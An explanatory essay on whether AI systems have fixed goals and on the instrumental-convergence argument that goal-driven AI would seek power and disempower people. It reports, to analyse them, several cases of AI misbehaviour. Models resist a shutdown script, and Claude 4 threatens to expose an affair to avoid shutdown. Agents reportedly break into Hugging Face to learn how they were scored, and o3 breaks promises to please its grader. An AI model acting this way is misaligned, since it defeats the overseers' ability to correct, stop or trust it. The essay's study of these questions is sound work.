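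A goal can also be stored in an agent's tools. A travel assistant might keep a file with the instruction "book the cheapest flight to Rome" and give it to a language model before every step. If someone changed "Rome" to "Paris", the assistant would book a flight to Paris. The assistant as a whole meets the conditions for an internal goal, but the state that specifies the goal is in the file. A probe might find a representation of Rome in the network while it was reading the file and none after the file was removed. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) draws the boundary even wider, using Kenton and colleagues' definition of agency and describing an agentic system in terms of the interaction between people, AI agents and their surroundings.

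Combining several copies of a model can change a test result even if the network stays the same. Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers in groups of up to 32 and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias didn't change. If one copy has a bias² of 4 and a variance of 8, its error-incoherence is 67 per cent. Averaging eight copies reduces variance to 1 and error-incoherence to 20 per cent, so the group's mistakes would look mostly consistent even though a single copy's would look mostly random.

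A group's most visible effect also does not always reveal its members' goals. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that OpenAI's agents seemed to have broken into the AI company Hugging Face mainly to understand how their evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers.

Researchers can test whether a group is maintaining an outcome by redirecting one member and seeing whether the others take over its work, much as an engineer disables a robot's vacuum to see whether it fetches a broom. If they do, the goal might be in every member or only in a message they all read. To find out which, the researchers would also have to change the message and see whether the group followed it.

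## What the criticism does to arguments about AI risk

The best-known argument for expecting a catastrophe from advanced AI starts with a system that has a goal and ends with people losing control of their future. Some critics think the argument treats AI systems as far more unified than they are. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), for example, objects to the argument's view of an agent as a "unitary optimizer", because language models succeed by adapting to each prompt, even when their answers to different prompts imply inconsistent values. Parts of the argument would be easier to make if an AI system had a single highest goal, but most of its steps need only much weaker assumptions.

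### From a goal to power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its usual form in 2012. Like Omohundro, he expected intelligent agents with almost any final goal to stay in operation, acquire resources and keep their present goals. *Institutional AI* notes that even a system that only calculated digits of π would have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove anything that threatened it.

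*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that someone can predict that an agent will pursue power without knowing its final goals, provided the agent is minimally rational about means. But the agent must have goals, as *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* concedes in a footnote to its discussion of the related thesis that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal.

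| Step in the argument | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The system has a goal and acts on it | Some goal, which may be temporary |
| Power would help it reach the goal | A goal that more resources would serve |
| It works this out and looks for power | Competent planning |
| It carries on until it has a great deal of power | A goal that lasts as long as the plan |
| None of its other goals stops it | A single highest goal, or several with weights that let it go ahead |
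| It resists attempts to change its goal | A habit of judging the future by its present goal |
| It takes enough power to disempower humanity for good | A goal that keeps benefiting from more power, and too little concern for people |

A single highest goal would guarantee the fifth step, but no step requires one, and no step requires a goal that never changes. Joe Carlsmith's longer version of the argument adds that people will have strong incentives to build such systems, and that safe ones will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive.

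In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) mainly targets the fifth and seventh steps. He separates three claims: that power would help agents reach their goals, that they would pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of catastrophe. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

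Suppose a household robot could gain 50 points' worth of clean floor by locking the family out. If clean floors are its only goal, it locks the door. If it also loses 80 points for keeping people out of their home, it leaves the door open. But it would still lock the door if the designer had set the penalty at 8, or if the gain were 500. Thorstad calls the first failure "catastrophic underweighting" and the second "rapid swamping". A second goal therefore protects people only if it has enough weight. A theorist could also combine the two goals into one total, so the number of goals a robot has is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Thorstad is right that the argument needs premises about what an agent's goals are and how it weighs them.

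*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom also needs an account of what it means to "help", or promote, a goal. For example, a lottery ticket slightly raises anyone's chance of becoming rich, but most people who want to be rich don't buy one every day.

### Why assume a fixed goal?

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist questioned some common assumptions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle about as wide a range of intellectual tasks as people can. *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* describes an imagined AGI whose abilities sit inside a "wrapper". The wrapper has a single final goal, which nothing the AGI learns can change, and it determines which abilities the AGI uses at any moment. A wrapper with the goal of making paperclips might make the AGI play chess, but the skill needed to win would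 come from the AGI's abilities.

According to nostalgebraist, people don't have this structure. Their goals change, often with their approval, yet they became far more capable than other apes. They can also reason across many areas of life. Someone might choose a chess move to win a game, win the game to win a tournament, and use the prize money to hire a car to fetch milk. This takes a long chain of means and ends, but no goal that governs the person's whole life. Theorists had argued that a system with a wrapper would protect its goal, but nostalgebraist replies that this doesn't explain how a system would get a wrapper.

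This challenge is mainly about whether the goal is fixed. A robot that wants only clean floors this month and only a quiet house next month has a single highest goal at any one time, but it has no wrapper because that goal changes.

Rob Bensinger, then at the AI-risk nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered that systems may start with unstable goals and end up with stable ones, because stable systems have more influence over the future. He imagined Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Human-Alice and werewolf-Alice want different things, so human-Alice might chain up the werewolf or look for a cure. Or the two might agree to become one agent whose goals are a compromise between theirs. Neither needs a permanent goal to want stable goals, because whichever is in charge wants her present goals to prevail.

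Another reply was that a mind whose goals keep shifting would still pursue most of the same instrumental goals. A robot that cleans one week and makes deliveries the next needs a charged battery in both. This is convincing for things that help quickly, but less so for large projects whose benefits come later. Suppose the robot must stop work for ten days to build a workshop that will double its output. It will make up the lost work only 20 days after stopping, so a goal that will last a week gives it no reason to start.

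Some people accept that the first AGIs may lack a wrapper but expect them to build successors that have one, since a system with a fixed goal would pursue it more efficiently. But an AGI with changeable goals would have to decide which goals to make permanent, and it might be as reluctant as a person would be.

A machine with a fixed highest goal also doesn't have to be stubborn. Stuart Russell and others have proposed machines whose goal is to satisfy people's preferences, which they have to learn. Suppose such a machine thinks that bringing coffee has a 95 per cent chance of being worth 1 and a 5 per cent chance of being a disaster worth −1,000. The expected value is 0.95 − 50 = −49.05, so the machine has a reason to ask first.

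A later reader of nostalgebraist's essay thought that any pull towards a fixed goal would be "absolutely tiny" compared with the pull towards goals that people specify. Otherwise, the reader argued, people would be strategic about everything they do, and they aren't. The comparison with people is helpful but doesn't settle the question, because an advanced AI might be able to rewrite its own program, which people can't do with their brains.

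### Loosemore's dopamine drip

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore had earlier attacked the idea of an AI driven by one explicit goal. His 2014 paper *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* considers an AI told to make people happy that puts everyone on a dopamine drip against their will. This AI would have to be clever enough to overpower humanity, yet treat its literal reading of the instruction as beyond question, despite overwhelming evidence that the reading was wrong. Loosemore doubted that a machine that reasoned so badly could become so capable. He preferred designs in which a large number of weak constraints jointly determine what the system does, so that no single statement can override the rest.

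Bensinger and others have answered this kind of argument by distinguishing understanding an instruction from caring about its purpose. A machine whose goal was to count smiles could know that its designers wanted happiness. This is a good reply for a machine that stores its goal separately from its knowledge. Loosemore's better point is that designers don't have to build a machine that way.

Thorstad reports a small test of a system closer to the kind Loosemore prefers. He asked the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons, so the instruction to pursue one aim didn't erase its other responses. But a model's answer is weak evidence of what it would do, since another model, o3, broke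 explicit promises when it believed that its grader rewarded finishing the task.

### Whether many parts become one maximiser

Bensinger's werewolf story relies on the idea that conflict wastes resources. Suppose one of a robot's programs opens the blinds for the plants and another closes them to protect the carpet, a hundred times a day. Both would do better if they stopped fighting, but they could do this without adopting a joint goal, by taking turns, with the blinds open until noon and closed afterwards. They would also have to foresee the conflict and keep to an agreement. Ana and Ben, for example, get stuck in flat C because Ben can't make a binding promise. The modular agent at Princeton also suggests that division isn't always wasteful. If modular designs are more efficient, an AI might develop something like an internal market, which need not have a single utility function.

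Some people have also suggested that a goal-directed part of an AI will tend to remove the other parts. This depends on what that part can change. The clever side module in Scott Alexander's robot, for example, couldn't change the program that fired the laser. A planner may also have good reason to keep a reflex that works faster than it can plan. Training doesn't reliably remove old tendencies either, as Brown and Young found when they retrained their maze agents.

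Self-modification might make a system more consistent, but only if it already has a goal that gives it a reason to change, as Omohundro's chess robot does. A system could also be stable without maximising anything. For example, a robot that accepts any plan that leaves 90 per cent of the floor clean could inspect its own program, find that the program meets this standard, and change nothing.

The pressure from training is easier to observe, since long projects reward the persistence that Soares associates with wanting things. But an agent can persist within each project without having the same goal in all of them, just as a builder can be equally determined to finish a kitchen in March and a bathroom in April.

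Recent experiments give some support to both sides. One would expect the growing influence of o3's beliefs about its grader if training were making its behaviour more unified. But Hägele and colleagues found that longer reasoning made models' mistakes less consistent. These results are compatible, because a model can reliably favour its grader's approval and make erratic mistakes in trying to win it.

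### Models that avoid shutdown

Researchers have also tested whether persistence on a task makes a model avoid shutdown. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) reviews the test he considers most comprehensive, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They asked thirteen models to solve a list of maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, they told each model that using the command again would run a script that shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

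An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when it was told to comply even if this interfered with its task, and to 2 per cent when the instruction took priority over all others.

A team at Google DeepMind then told three leading models to shut themselves down by continuing to use the command. The models stopped resisting, even when the team told them that the shutdown was meant to wipe them out and replace them with a more capable system. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted more in that case. The results suggest that the models had resisted because they were trying to finish the task and were unsure which instruction mattered more.

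Thorstad stresses that this was a single task with nothing serious at stake, and that most of the thirteen models gave little cause for concern. He is right that it shows very little about catastrophes, but it does illustrate how little the early steps of the argument require. Capable models got round a shutdown script when given only a short list of maths problems. In another experiment, Claude 4 read fictional emails implying that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

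Thorstad also examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can influence its own shutdown button. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will press the button. The agent can reduce this to 10 per cent by guarding the button or raise it to 90 per cent by trying to press the button itself. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent plans ahead, has transitive preferences and doesn't mind tampering with the button. He proves that such an agent will guard the button if it prefers the outcome of staying on, and try to press the button if it prefers the outcome of being shut down.

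This result requires only a preference, not a highest goal. It doesn't apply to an agent with no preference between running and shutting down, as Ana and Ben have none between flats A and B. Thorstad suggests another exception. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when he asks. An AI could likewise prefer to keep working unless someone asked it to stop.

### Whether an agent has reason to keep its goal

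Arguments that an agent will preserve its goals often start with the example of Gandhi. If someone offered him a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he doesn't want people to die. By the same reasoning, an AI that wants paperclips should resist a change that would make it want something else.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing ends for good reasons). Bostrom's argument uses only means-rationality. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take a necessary means to a goal it has, because by the time it fails to take the means, it no longer has the goal.

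A critic replied to Southan and colleagues with a simplified version of one of their examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. Southan and colleagues would say that she isn't irrational on the second day, because she no longer wants a blue wall. The critic answered that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and keeping the goal is necessary for getting one.

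Whether an agent accepts a change to its goal depends largely on how it evaluates its future. Suppose a robot wants clean rooms and can clean ten a day for 30 days. An update on the first night would make it want polished spoons instead, and it can polish 20 a day. It can accept the update or block it.

| How the robot scores each choice | Score if it blocks the update | Score if it accepts | What it does |
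|---|---|---|---|
| By its present goal, for all 30 days | 300 | 10 | Blocks the update |
| By its present goal, for the first day only | 10 | 10 | Has no preference |
| By whatever goal it has on each day | 300 | 590 | Accepts the update |

The robot in the first row behaves as Omohundro and Bostrom predict. Several critics thought that Southan and colleagues must have been imagining one of the other two. Southan denied this in the online discussion of the paper. He said that preserving a goal usually helps to achieve it, and that the paper claims only that abandoning a goal isn't instrumentally irrational, without predicting what an AI will do. He also thought it plausible that AIs could keep their goals for other reasons. Another critic objected that something an agent doesn't care about achieving in the future is hardly a goal.

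The critics have the stronger argument about Marian, since she neglects something that her present goal requires. But the dispute shows that goal preservation comes from a particular way of planning, not just from having a goal. To predict whether a trained system will resist a change to its goals, researchers would need to know which row of the table it resembles.

### Counting reward functions

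Alex Turner and colleagues tried to put the argument about power on a mathematical footing in 2021. They defined the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to do well from there, whatever its rewards turn out to be:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × average of (*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*))

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward in state *s*, *V*\*(*s*) is the largest total reward available from *s*, and *γ* is the discount on later rewards.

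Suppose a robot can either switch off for good or enter a room with three places, where it can reach any place in one move and stay there. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The off state has a power of 0.5, because the robot gets the same reward forever and that reward averages 0.5. The room has a power of 0.75, because the robot can settle in the best of the three places, and the highest of three random numbers averages 0.75.

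There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the off state and the three places. The highest reward is at one of the three places in 18 of them and in the off state in the other six. In this sense, "most" reward functions favour staying on. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result and conjecture that agents with such reward functions would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

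One of Thorstad's three objections is that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, not about wanting to disempower people. In the theorem, "power" means only the ability to achieve one's goals, which an agent that wanted to save whales would also seek. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* tests Bostrom's thesis with decision theory. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds some bias towards keeping options open, but argues that disempowering humanity could close options off by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

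Thorstad also imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and the room still has three, the state with the highest reward is in Dreamland in nine cases out of twelve. By the same reasoning, most agents should choose Dreamland, which would give people an easy way to make agents harmless. If a sophisticated agent would instead notice that all nine states are much the same, counting states is a poor guide to its choices about shutdown too.

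His remaining objection is that we learn little about an agent by rearranging its values. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he was never close to having those values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do means more rearrangements would make him a criminal, but it doesn't make him more dangerous.

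These objections show that the theorem can't establish what trained systems are likely to want. They don't affect Omohundro's derivation, which starts from a goal the system already has. Thorstad also expects harmful misgeneralisation to become less likely as systems grow more capable and train in a wider range of environments. That may be true of simple mistakes, such as collecting useless keys, but the o3 experiment suggests more training doesn't always bring a system closer to what its developers want.

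### Harm without a highest goal

Nostalgebraist thought an AGI without a wrapper would be much less dangerous than one with one, partly because people might persuade it to change its mind. But such an AGI could still end humanity's position as the dominant species.

Conflict between parts can also do damage. Suppose an office has a heater that runs below 22 °C and a cooler that runs above 20 °C. At 21 °C both run all day as they were set to, though no setting in the building calls for the high electricity bill that results. Similarly, two pumps that gave a patient drugs with opposite effects on blood pressure could hold the pressure steady while the doses rose to a dangerous level.

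A system can also cause harm that none of its parts represents. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to harvest trees as fast as possible in a place where they were plentiful. In new environments, it cut down the forest. This behaviour doesn't show that the agent wanted deforestation, and it may have had no internal representation of how many trees were left.

One contributor to an online discussion described how a chess program might harm other software without knowing about it. The program uses more memory as it searches more moves. When the computer runs out of memory, its operating system may close other programs to free some up. The chess program can then search further and win more often, so training could reinforce a habit of using up memory early in the game. The case is hypothetical, and the benefit might be too small or irregular for the program to learn from. If it did happen,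 changing the program's goal from winning to drawing might not help, because a deeper search would be useful for both. An engineer could prevent it by limiting the program's memory, but she would first have to notice that other programs were closing.
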